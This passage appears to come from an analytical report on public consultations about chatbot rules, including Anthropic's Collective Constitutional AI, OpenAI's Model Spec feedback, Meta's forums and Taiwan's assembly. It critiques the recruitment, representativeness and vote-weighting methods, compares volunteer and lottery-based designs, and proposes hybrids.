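YouGov then weighted the answers by age, gender and education, and in the United States also by race. Chang and colleagues conclude that the results therefore generalize to each country's population. That does not follow, because weighting works only if the participants think like other people of the same age, gender and education.

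The American participants were probably more likely than other Americans to have used a chatbot. Before the forum, 59.5% of them had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. In a Pew survey from seven months earlier, which Huang and colleagues cite, most Americans had heard of ChatGPT but few had tried it. Chatbot use grew during 2023, but probably not fast enough to close that gap.

The difference matters because people who had not used chatbots were generally more cautious where the two groups disagreed. They were much less willing, for example, to let chatbots be offensive. Suppose that 60% of users and 40% of non-users support a proposal. Support would be 52% in a forum where 60% of people are users, but 44% in a country where 20% are. Chang and colleagues found that users and non-users held similar views on most questions, so the error would usually be smaller.

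The forum also had a control group of 1,108 people who answered both surveys but did not join the discussions. They had also said they were interested, so comparing them with the participants can show whether discussion changed people's minds, but not whether interested people differ from everyone else. If YouGov asked any of the same questions about AI to the roughly 10,900 people who were interviewed but not interested, their answers would show how much the invitation had skewed the group.

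In October 2024 the partners held another forum, on how AI agents should interact with users and offer them personalized experiences, according to the Stanford lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Meta lists 887 participants from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa under the heading "Representative Sample". That averages 177 per country, and even a perfect random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

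The Collective Intelligence Project consults far fewer people per country. Its consultations bring together 1,000 people from more than 70 countries every two months, according to Prolific, which recruits them. The project's *Global Dialogues* describes sessions of 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, an online platform for group discussion. Some questions stay the same in each round, and others come from companies, governments and research groups.

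The Collective Intelligence Project called one of these groups a "stratified representative sample" when a reader asked about its methods. Stratifying means dividing the population into categories and deciding in advance how many people to take from each. The sample may match the world on the chosen traits, but it can include only people who have signed up with Prolific, which excludes anyone without internet access. With 1,000 people from 70 countries, the average country has only 14 participants. A random sample of 14 would have a margin of error of about 26 percentage points, so readers can learn little about most individual countries from the results.

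The repeated questions are more useful. If people on Prolific are always ten points more favorable to AI than the public, a rise from 60% to 65% among them indicates a five-point rise in the public. This works only if the gap stays the same. It could change if Prolific starts recruiting in new places, or if more participants let a chatbot write their answers.

### Random text messages in Taiwan

In March 2024 Taiwan's government held an online assembly on how large platforms should use AI to deal with false information. The subject was narrower than chatbot behavior in general, but the recruitment came much closer to a lottery. Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, gives the numbers:

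- The organizers sent 200,000 text messages to randomly generated mobile numbers.
- They received 1,760 valid replies, or 0.88% of the number of messages.
- On March 23, 447 people attended.
- 436 stayed to the end and completed the surveys before and after the discussions.

The messages came from the government's official "111" number. The organizers selected participants from the people who replied, so that the group would match Taiwan's population by gender, age and place of residence, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. They also wanted about half the participants to be people who need a computer or the internet at work.

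Messaging random phone numbers reaches people who would never join a survey panel or read a company's blog. It also makes it hard for an organized group to dominate the consultation, because its members can't arrange to be contacted. The chances of selection are not perfectly equal, since a person with two phones is twice as likely to be drawn and people without phones are excluded. Some of the numbers may also have been unassigned, in which case the response rate among people who could be reached was higher than 0.88%.

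Even so, only a tiny share of the people invited replied, so self-selection could still have skewed the group.

Some participants may not have come through the lottery. The ministry planned for the organizers to recruit about 50 digital professionals by sending the questionnaire to technology and news companies or sharing it on social networks. At the assembly, 12 of the 44 discussion groups consisted of people who work in the digital sector. If these groups were of average size, they held about 120 people, more than a quarter of the assembly. Any of them who came through a company or a social network had volunteered in response to an open call.

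Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, has called the method a "lottocracy" and described the 447 participants as mirroring the population. The quotas support that claim for gender, age and residence, but not for how much people trust the government or care about AI, both of which probably influence who answers a text message from a ministry.

Tang and Landemore have since proposed something much larger in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026): a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign aims to make community assemblies and global public deliberation part of international AI governance, but in September 2026 it was still working out how to design such assemblies.

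### Who wrote the proposals

Organizers decide both whom to recruit and what participants may answer about. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gave participants the most freedom. They used Polis, a website where people vote Agree, Disagree or Pass on short statements and add their own. The organizers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution.

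Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. Like the Rating Impact threshold on Community Notes, this rule made people evaluate others' work before contributing their own. But Polis only counted the votes, so even someone who disagreed with every popular statement could add a new one after 30 votes.

The participants cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements, or about 38 votes per person. (Huang and colleagues give the average per person as 34, but that is the average per statement.) The Collective Intelligence Project alone then decided which statements to remove as hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant, badly phrased, technically infeasible or duplicate, and 275 remained.

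Some of the moderators' decisions were debatable, as Anthropic acknowledges. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because they thought changing a constitution could not give the model that ability. The person who wrote it might have replied that the public should discuss this kind of rule.

The organizers also removed participants they considered invalid. The published chart of opinion groups includes 1,094 people, 92 more than the final count, which suggests they removed about 8%.

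OpenAI's participants had less control over the subject. They did not read the Model Spec. Instead, each of them looked at between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, ranked four possible responses to each one, and explained the ranking. They could also write their own criteria for a good answer. OpenAI wrote the proposals to change the Model Spec afterward, using two methods:

- A researcher read the participants' answers and drafted changes, and an AI model checked whether their explanations supported each one.
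- An AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes, and tested which of them would bring the Model Spec closer to the participants' rankings.

The researcher noticed things the AI model missed, for example that participants would want a chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method is easier to use with more people. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether they agreed with the proposals from either method.

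In Meta's 2023 forum, participants discussed and rated 38 proposals that the organizers had written, with arguments for and against each. An advisory committee had checked the materials. The Taiwanese assembly also worked from prepared options. In both, small groups could raise new points by writing questions for experts, but participants could not put a new proposal to a vote.

### How the votes counted

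To choose statements for the public constitution, Huang and colleagues used a form of bridging. Polis sorted the participants into two groups based on how they had voted, much as Community Notes places raters on a line. The researchers then scored each statement by

group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

and kept the statements with the highest scores. The lowest score that qualified was 0.723, which is a demanding standard. The table uses invented statements, with group A making up 65% of participants, as it did in the published chart.

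| Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All participants | Score | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | Yes |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 90% | 80% | 86.5% | 0.72 | No |
| 98% | 60% | 85% | 0.59 | No |

The researchers chose the cut-off to match the length of Anthropic's existing constitution, not because they had a view about how much agreement is enough. That constitution contained 95 separate ideas, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. They wanted similar lengths to make the comparison fair and reduce the risk that training would fail. If Anthropic's constitution had been shorter, a statement would have needed more public agreement to be included in the public one.

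Chance also affected results near the cut-off. Even if every vote had gone to the 275 statements that the moderators kept, those statements would still have averaged only 139 votes each, about 49 of them from the smaller group. If 80% of those 49 people agree, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, enough to move the third statement in the table well above or below the cut-off.

Huang and colleagues say everyone has an equal ability to express views and vote. But when the two groups agree with a statement about equally, one vote from the smaller group moves the statement's score 1.8 times as much as one from the larger group. This extra influence results from bridging and is not a reward for past behavior. It depends on how many others vote the same way, and people cannot lose it by being outvoted.

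The consensus rule also kept two of the organizers' own starting statements out of the constitution, because the two groups disagreed about them. One was that an AI system should put the common good ahead of individual rights, and the other was that it should put personal responsibility and liberty ahead of collective welfare. The method can identify principles that most people accept, but a company still has to decide what its model should do when those principles conflict.

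*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), a project in an OpenAI program on democratic input, also used bridging, which looks for agreement between opposing groups, and combined the results with expert advice. Organizers have therefore borrowed bridging without also adopting scores for individual participants.

Meta's and Taiwan's organizers weighted participants by traits such as age and gender so that each group counted in proportion to its size. In OpenAI's study, someone who reviewed 20 prompts supplied four times as many rankings as someone who reviewed five, and could have had four times the influence if OpenAI pooled the rankings without adjusting for this. Such pooling would reward effort, as Community Notes does when people rate more notes, but it would not reward agreement.

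### What changed afterward

Anthropic trained a research model on the public constitution and compared it with an otherwise similar model trained on the company's own constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions in a test of whether models rely on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. The reduction for disability was among the largest. Participants had asked for a chatbot that was accessible to disabled people, which Anthropic's constitution did not specifically cover.

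About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public version put more emphasis on being objective and showing all sides of an issue. Anthropic trained both versions on the same prompts, some of which had little to do with the new principles. This may have reduced the effect on the model, and the company describes it as likely a mistake.

OpenAI changed its rules as a result of its consultation. To find disagreements, it had an AI model use the Model Spec to rank the same responses that participants ranked, and participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. This probably overstates public support for the Model Spec, because OpenAI had already trained the model on data about people's preferences. Participants and the model could therefore agree even where the Model Spec was unclear or didn't address an issue.

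The gaps mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. Its internal reviewers also considered risks that participants had no reason to think about when judging a single response, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists this kind of consultation among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

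Meta published the results of its 2023 forum so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them too. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) describes the forum as a discussion of principles that chatbots could reflect, which does not commit Meta to following the participants' conclusions. The forum raised the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain and from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States.

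The Collective Intelligence Project wants its open data to inform decisions and help people build tests of AI systems. Zarinah Agnew, its research director, reports that nearly one in five people find it acceptable to form a romantic relationship with an AI, and concludes that the "global public" is surprisingly open to the idea. The figure comes from people who take paid surveys online, and they may be more comfortable with technology than people who never use the internet. For an earlier series of assemblies in 2023 and 2024, the organization recruited OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute as "committed audiences", which promised to consider the results but did not commit to adopting them.

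In Taiwan, about 85% of participants supported stronger self-regulation by large platforms. Support for using technology to identify AI-generated content rose by 2.6 points to 89%. On April 17, less than a month after the assembly, the government discussed the results with international technology companies, which responded favorably to the idea of submitting their language models to a state evaluation center. The ministry also links the assembly to a draft law that would require online advertisements to disclose deepfakes of people. Taiwan's cabinet may have included that rule for other reasons, so the draft law is weaker evidence of the assembly's influence than the meeting is.

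### Which claims to be representative hold up

| Consultation | Type of recruitment | Organizers' claim | What the method supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on the Model Spec, 2024 | Open call | None | A collection of suggestions |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Quota sample with screening | A representative sample of US adults | A rough match on four traits among people who follow AI |
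| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | Source not named | A diverse group | Views of a varied group of people who read English |
| Meta's forum, 2023 | Quota sample from opt-in panels | Results that apply to each country's population | A match on a few traits among panel members willing to spend a weekend on AI |
| Global Dialogues | Quota sample from Prolific | A stratified representative sample | Balance on chosen traits among people who take paid surveys |
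| Taiwan's assembly, 2024 | Lottery, then quotas, with some professionals recruited separately | A group that mirrors the population | A nearly random invitation, and a match on a few traits among those who accepted |

Anthropic has been more careful in some places than in others about how far its sample represents the public. The *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) calls the sample "roughly representative", and Huang and colleagues write that they want to avoid claiming to represent the will of the US public as a whole. But their conclusion presents the high level of agreement as a sign that public participation could transcend partisan divides. The screening makes that harder to judge, because people who follow AI news may agree with each other more than Americans in general.

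None of these organizers reports asking an open group and a random sample the same questions, which would show directly how much recruitment affects the answers. Taiwan's assembly came close, because its digital professionals discussed similar topics in separate groups. But they did different work from the other participants, and some of them also joined in a different way, so either factor could explain a difference in their answers.

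Anthropic could have compared recruitment methods cheaply. Alongside its paid sample, it could have advertised a second, identical Polis page on social media, invited a third group from randomly chosen addresses, and kept each group's votes separate. With 400 people in each group answering the same question, it would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between any two groups. The third group would be necessary because people in the paid sample had also volunteered, by joining a panel, so their answers could match those of the social media volunteers and still differ from the public's.

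## Earned influence or selection by lot for AI consultations

A consultation on AI behavior could borrow any one of the Community Notes rules without the others. It could let anyone volunteer, make people earn the right to propose changes, or give more weight to people with good rating records. The last rule is the hardest to defend because it requires a way to tell good ratings from bad ones.

### What each rule would do

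Suppose a company wants to know how its chatbot should respond when users ask for its opinion on abortion. It sets up a website where people can propose rules and rate each other's proposals.

If anyone can volunteer, the site is cheap and can run all year. But the company won't learn what the public thinks, because it can't calculate how far the volunteers differ from everyone else. The site is also easy to capture. If 2,000 volunteers are evenly split and 300 members of a campaign join and vote together, support for the campaign's position rises from 50% to about 57%. In a country of 50 million adults, a random sample of 2,000 would have only about a 1% chance of including any of those 300 people.

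Making people earn the right to propose would save reading time. If 1,000 people each rate 30 out of 1,000 proposals, each proposal gets about 30 ratings. The margin of error is about 18 percentage points, even if the raters are a random sample. With 250 proposals, it falls to about 9 points.

However, X's version of this rule would tend to keep out people with unusual opinions, who are the most likely to propose something new, because they would take longest to match enough verdicts. A minimum number of votes, like the one in Anthropic's consultation, also takes work but doesn't test anyone's opinions.

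Weighting ratings by each rater's record costs almost nothing once the software exists. It deters careless attackers, though a patient group can build good records before it attacks. It works badly with random samples, because newly invited people have no record. It also gives participants unequal influence, so the company would need to show that people with good records judge better.

### Good ratings need a standard

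A fact-checker could check the note about the old flood photograph by finding the newspaper that first printed the picture. An outsider can therefore confirm that someone who is often right about such notes has some skill. Nobody can look up whether a chatbot should share an opinion on abortion, and if the only standard is the group's own verdict, a good record shows only that a person usually agrees with the group.

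Suppose that 60% of participants belong to one camp and 40% to another. On every divisive question, 80% of the larger camp and 20% of the smaller one answer yes, so overall support is 56% and the majority verdict is yes. Half of all the questions are divisive, and on the other half everyone matches the verdict 95% of the time. Over many questions, the match rates are

- larger camp: (95% + 80%) / 2 = 87.5%
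- smaller camp: (95% + 20%) / 2 = 57.5%

With the Community Notes cut-off of 0.66, the software would drop nearly everyone in the smaller camp. Reported support on divisive questions would rise from 56% to about 80%, even though the people dropped had answered carefully and honestly.

Bridging would prevent some of this, because many divisive questions would never get a verdict. But people's records would then mostly cover questions on which the camps agree, so they would be poor evidence of who judges divisive questions well. People who care about their scores may also start giving the answers they expect to win, although the evidence that this happened on Community Notes is weak.

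This argument applies even if moral questions have right answers. The company would still need a method for identifying the people who get them right, and those who disagree would have to be able to accept that method.

Participants' track records are more useful for the factual questions in a consultation. For example, participants might predict how often a new rule would make the chatbot refuse to tell nurses about drug doses. The company could test the rule, see who predicted well, and give those people more weight on similar questions, though it would have no reason to give them more weight on a moral question such as abortion.

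### Competence and the right to a say

An organizer can screen out careless participants without rewarding agreement. For example, the organizer could show people a proposed rule that the chatbot should present arguments from both sides without giving its own view, then ask what the chatbot should do under that rule if a user asks whether abortion is wrong. The text of the rule determines the correct answer, so people can pass whether or not they like the rule.

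Some philosophers would go further and give competent people more political power. Jason Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, asks readers to imagine three juries that each convict a defendant. The first ignored the trial, the second relied on wishful thinking and conspiracy theories, and the third convicted the defendant for being Muslim. Brennan argues that the state should not enforce any of these verdicts, even one that happens to be correct.

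Under Brennan's competence principle, it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property, or to change their prospects significantly, through a decision made incompetently or by incompetent people. Voters hold this power over others, so Brennan would limit voting to people who can demonstrate competence, for example by passing an exam on basic social science and the candidates.

The principle concerns how people decide, whichever side they choose. A juror who sleeps through the trial and votes with the majority violates it, while a lone dissenter who followed the evidence satisfies it. An agreement score would rank the sleeping juror higher. So even accepting Brennan's whole argument gives no reason to use X's scoring on questions of value.

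The philosopher David Estlund denies that knowing more entitles someone to more power. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he puts the objection to the economist Bryan Caplan: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, Catholics would be entitled to rule everyone else if Catholicism were true. Estlund thinks expertise can justify power only if people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept the claim to expertise. He doubts that any ranking of citizens by political knowledge would pass that test.

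Estlund also worries that educated people may share some trait that harms their moral judgment. Caplan's research controlled for race, class, gender and religion, but Estlund answers that other traits might also go along with education. He doesn't claim that they do, but thinks it is enough that a reasonable person could think so. *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* describes another version of the objection, that giving more power to already advantaged groups is unjust in itself.

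Brennan replies that he only wants to stop incompetent people from being the boss, not to make experts the boss. He accepts for the sake of argument that a voter exam would be unjust, but he thinks it would be less unjust than rule by incompetent voters. He compares it to a minimum voting age, which he considers about as unjust because it also excludes some competent people. He admits that a governing party might use the exam to disenfranchise its opponents, and suggests that one American state try it first.

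The comparison with a voting age is weaker than it looks, because everyone who lives long enough reaches 18, while an exam could exclude the same groups for life. Brennan responds that nearly anyone could pass with enough effort. If oppressed groups failed more often, he would blame the earlier injustice rather than the exam, just as we don't blame the rule requiring surgeons to have medical degrees. This argument doesn't apply to a consultation, because a surgeon from any background can remove an appendix, but a panel with few poor people on it is a bad guide to what poor people want from a chatbot.

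The political theorist Hélène Landemore also contrasts politics with surgery in Swissinfo's *‘Parliaments project a distorted image of people and their problems’*, saying that nobody wants a poet or a cook to operate on them, but that a varied group does better at politics because its members have different strengths. In a 2022 symposium on her book *Open Democracy*, Joshua Cohen points out that the mathematical theorem she relies on assumes that everyone has the same goal. A varied panel may therefore be good at noticing how a rule could go wrong, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to settle a dispute about abortion.

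Brennan's principle applies less strongly to a consultation. It covers weighty decisions that a state imposes by force, whereas participants in a consultation usually advise a company that can ignore them. And if the company wants to know what the public thinks, leaving out people who know little about AI gives it the wrong answer.

Choosing participants by testing their understanding can also skew a consultation's results. Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, argue that choosing voters by their observed competence will often produce a biased group. Their concern is whether voters choose correctly, but the same kind of selection can bias an estimate of opinion.

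Suppose that 40% of adults are graduates, and that 90% of graduates and 60% of other adults pass the test. Graduates then make up half of those who pass. If 30% of graduates and 60% of other adults support a rule, true support is 48%, but the consultation's result is 45%. Weighting by education would fix this particular error. The organizer can also explain the proposal again, let people retake the test, and publish the results with and without those who failed.

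### Lotteries and the people left out

DemocracySpot's *New publication* uses the term "mini-publics" for randomly selected groups such as citizens' assemblies. Landemore wants such groups to write laws. Her newer book proposes replacing elected leaders with ordinary people chosen by lottery, according to Equality by Lot's *Review of Landemore’s Politics Without Politicians in The Guardian* (2026). She argues that a random group shares more of the public's preferences and experience than a parliament does. Fishkin wants governments to take account of his Deliberative Polls.

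In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, Lafont (2017) argues that giving mini-publics the power to decide would make a political system less democratic, because everyone else would have to obey a decision they had no part in. She considers two reasons why outsiders might trust such a group.

One argument for consulting a group chosen by lot is that its members reason well, but this doesn't require the group to mirror the public. If good reasoning is what matters, a panel of experts or one that includes foreigners might do better.

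The other reason is that its members resemble the public. But a panel that mirrors a divided public is divided too, and an outsider can't know in advance which side will win. As Lafont points out, someone who trusts Oxfam's advice on poverty can't also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite. Discussion also changes members' minds, so by the end the panel no longer mirrors a public that hasn't had the same discussion.

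Fishkin replies that outsiders don't have to follow the panel blindly, because they can examine its reasons. In a 2011 Deliberative Poll in Japan, support for moving to privately invested pensions fell from 69% to 29% after participants considered the risks. A government has to act on some idea of what people want, and Fishkin thinks it should use the informed one. He also proposes a national holiday on which everyone could join similar discussions, so few people would be left out.

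Referendums offer some evidence on whether outsiders come to share a panel's conclusions. Christopher Achen, writing in Mansbridge's symposium, says that voters have usually rejected proposals from citizens' assemblies when turnout was normal and the proposals were well publicized. A proposal in British Columbia nearly passed in a little-noticed first referendum but lost heavily in two later ones on the same topic. Irish voters agreed with their assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion, but Achen notes that polls already showed majorities for change.

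Landemore answers that this agreement is what a representative group should produce, and that politicians had been unwilling to act without it. She also cites an OECD review in which public authorities accepted at least half of the recommendations in 81% of the 55 cases with data. That is evidence that officials find the recommendations acceptable, not that the public consents to them. Landemore thinks the system needs referendums to be legitimate. Referendums would give outsiders a vote, but many would cast it without having studied the question, as Lafont warns.

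Achen also doubts that the lottery produces a representative group. About 80% of the people drawn in Iceland refused to take part, and well over 90% did in Canada and the Netherlands. In British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands, well-educated people had more than double their proportionate share of seats. Landemore replies that quotas, payment and childcare can correct much of this, and that elected parliaments are far less representative. She is right about parliaments, but a company can more cheaply survey a larger sample without asking anyone to give up several weekends.

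Lafont objects to mini-publics making binding decisions. She supports using them as evidence, for example to help a minority show that most people adopt its view once they know more. Most AI consultations are advisory. The company makes the decision, and the public hasn't consented to that either. People who dislike a chatbot's rules can often stop using it, but they can't avoid the effects of other people's use.

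A simple survey also avoids the problem of discussion changing panelists' views, as long as the company presents the answers as what people think now. Whichever method it uses, the company should tell participants whose interests to consider, because a person might want a blunt chatbot for personal use and still prefer a gentler one for everybody. Ethan Leib, in Mansbridge's symposium, cites a survey of the 150 members of France's citizens' convention on climate. Only 22 said they spoke for the public, while 35% said they spoke only for themselves.

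### What volunteers contribute

A small random sample can easily miss the people whom a rule affects most. Suppose 0.5% of adults use a screen reader, software that reads a display aloud. A sample of 400 would include two of them on average, with a 13% chance of including none. For an assembly of 40, that chance is 82%. Even if one or two are present, the others can outvote them on a rule that makes the chatbot unusable with a screen reader.

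Anyone can respond to an open call, including a blind user, a nurse who knows which questions patients are afraid to ask, and a teenager harmed by a chatbot's advice. A single clear report from one of them may be enough to fix a bad rule, because the company doesn't need to know how many people share a problem to learn that it exists.

These people may not have a solution. Cohen warns against turning all public discussion into practical problem-solving. He recalls that opponents of the Vietnam War could know something was wrong without having a plan to end it. A consultation should therefore accept complaints as well as proposed rules. A fixed questionnaire would not do this, and neither would a website that takes only finished proposals.

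Volunteers also stay involved longer than members of a random sample, who leave after answering their questions. A motivated volunteer may check six months later whether the company kept its promises. Community Notes could not process its notes without people who rate hundreds of them for free.

In Mansbridge's symposium, Daniela Cammack argues for open participation on the basis of consent. She says that people who stay away have accepted others' decisions only if they could have chosen to join, which they can't do under a lottery. Her model is the assembly of ancient Athens, which was open to all citizens and typically drew about a fifth of them.

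Landemore replies that time is scarce for people who work, and that farmers rarely attended the Athenian assembly. Her reply is convincing for a consultation on AI, because most people will never hear about a company's website, so their not taking part can't count as consent. But Cammack's argument is a good reason to let anyone contribute, even if a random sample has the final vote.

### Volunteers propose and a sample decides

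Mansbridge suggests judging each democratic body as part of a larger system, in which one form of representation may make up for the failures of another. A consultation could follow this advice by using volunteers for ideas and a random sample for votes:

1. Anyone may submit a rule or a complaint, without earning the right first.
2. Staff merge duplicates and publish everything they remove, with their reasons.
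3. The organizer makes a shortlist, choosing some proposals by the volunteers' ratings and drawing others by lot.
4. It invites a random sample of the target population and gives them the shortlist, with the volunteers' best arguments for and against each proposal.
5. Everyone in the sample has an equal vote on each proposal and can also vote to keep the current rule.
6. The company publishes the results and explains why it rejects any proposal that the sample supported.

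Landemore's *Open Democracy* describes something similar for governments, with a randomly selected body that receives proposals through citizens' initiatives and a permanent online platform. Athens is a rough precedent. Anyone could speak in the open assembly, but in the fourth century BC the Athenians moved some of its lawmaking powers to panels chosen by lot. But Athenians volunteered for their lotteries, so these had the same weakness as X's draw among applicants.

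Anthropic's consultation showed that ordinary participants can write usable principles for a chatbot. It did not test having one group write statements and another vote on them, because the same people did both.

The main risk is that volunteers control the agenda. If they propose only that the chatbot always give its opinion on abortion or that it never discuss the subject, the sample can't choose to have it present both sides. The sample should therefore be able to reject the whole list and add its own proposals. Drawing proposals by lot doesn't stop one group from flooding the list. If a group submits 900 of the 1,000 proposals, it will get about 18 of 20 places unless staff merge the duplicates first.

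### A sample that can overturn the volunteers

Volunteers could instead make most of the decisions, with a random sample checking some of them. X's filter based on population-sampled ratings works a little like this, but it draws only on contributors and can only withhold notes. A consultation could use a stronger version:

1. Volunteers rate every proposal, and the organizer marks each one as accepted or rejected.
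2. The organizer randomly selects some of the accepted proposals and some of the rejected ones.
3. A random sample of the public votes on these, without knowing what the volunteers decided.
4. If the sample clearly disagrees, its verdict replaces the volunteers' verdict, whether they had accepted the proposal or rejected it.
5. The organizer publishes the share of verdicts that the sample overturned.

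Suppose the volunteers have judged 1,000 proposals and got 5% of them wrong by the public's standards. If the organizer checks 50, the check has a 92% chance of including at least one wrong verdict. At 400 votes per proposal, the check needs 20,000 votes, which 1,000 people could supply by voting on 20 proposals each.

This is a good way to measure how often the volunteers go wrong, but on average it would catch only two or three of the 50 wrong verdicts. If the errors turned out to be concentrated in one subject, the organizer could send all the proposals on that subject to the sample.

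Twitter's surveys of users outside the program are the closest evidence that this can work, although their results did not overturn any notes.

The sample may also overturn a verdict that the volunteers reached for a good reason. For example, it might approve a picture-based identity check that volunteers had rejected because blind people could not complete it. Lafont would treat a disagreement between a mini-public and wider opinion as a reason to reconsider the question, and the same approach makes sense here. The organizer could show the sample the volunteers' reasons and hold a second vote before changing the verdict.

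### Caps and attention tests

The organizer verifies that each participant has only one account, caps how many ratings each person can give per month, and assigns proposals at random so that people can't use all their ratings on one cause.

The case for caps rests on the influence of the busiest raters, as reported in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*. But the paper's simulation removed those raters entirely, so it can't show what a cap would do.

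In a rough calculation for a pool of 1,000 people with the averages from that study, the busiest 200 give about 570 ratings each and the other 800 give about 35. If everyone gave exactly their group's average, a cap of 100 ratings per person would reduce the busiest group's share from 80% to 42%, but it would also cut the total from 142,000 ratings to 48,000. Community Notes could hardly manage with so few, since many notes already get too few ratings, but a consultation with a short list of proposals could.

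The cap fails if people can open extra accounts. It also doesn't change who volunteers, so it can't correct a pool made up of enthusiasts.

Attention tests could replace agreement scores in any of these designs. The organizer would write the test questions before seeing any opinions and have people with opposing views check that the answers don't favor a side. All participants who pass would count equally, however often they disagreed with the majority.

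The tests that Zhang and colleagues used to detect AI agents rarely flagged real people, but those tests did not measure whether anyone understood a proposal. An AI agent could easily pass a test of understanding, and so could members of a well-organized campaign. Tests can remove careless answers, but the organizer still needs to control invitations to keep out people who answer carefully and coordinate with each other.

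### Comparing the designs

| Design | Accuracy about the public's views | Competence | Equal standing | Resistance to capture | Cost | Can it run continuously? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open volunteering | Unknown | Often high on details | Open to all, but few join | Weak | Low | Yes |
| Volunteers weighted by agreement | Unknown, and may hide minorities | Unproven on values | Unequal | Stops careless attackers | Low | Yes |
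| Random sample alone | Good if refusals cause little bias | Ordinary, higher after briefing | Equal chance of an invitation | Strong | High | In rounds |
| Volunteers propose, sample decides | Good for the listed proposals | Volunteers inform the sample | Equal final votes | Strong for votes, weaker for the agenda | High | Proposals yes, votes in rounds |
| Sample checks volunteers | Good for the verdicts it checks | Volunteers do most of the judging | Equal only in the checks | Moderate | Medium | Yes |
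| Volunteers with caps | Unknown | Loses some expert work | More equal among volunteers | Weak against extra accounts | Low | Yes, with fewer ratings |
| Attention tests in place of agreement scores | Depends on recruitment and on who fails | Removes careless answers | Equal among those who pass | Weak against organized groups | Low | Yes |

Working in rounds is less of a drawback for a consultation than it would be for Community Notes. A misleading post does most of its damage within hours, but a company that revises its chatbot's rules every few months can wait for a vote. It could keep a panel of 1,200 randomly invited people, each serving for six months, and replace 200 of them every month. Six months of answering questions about chatbots may change people's opinions, so the company should compare new members' answers with those of members about to leave.
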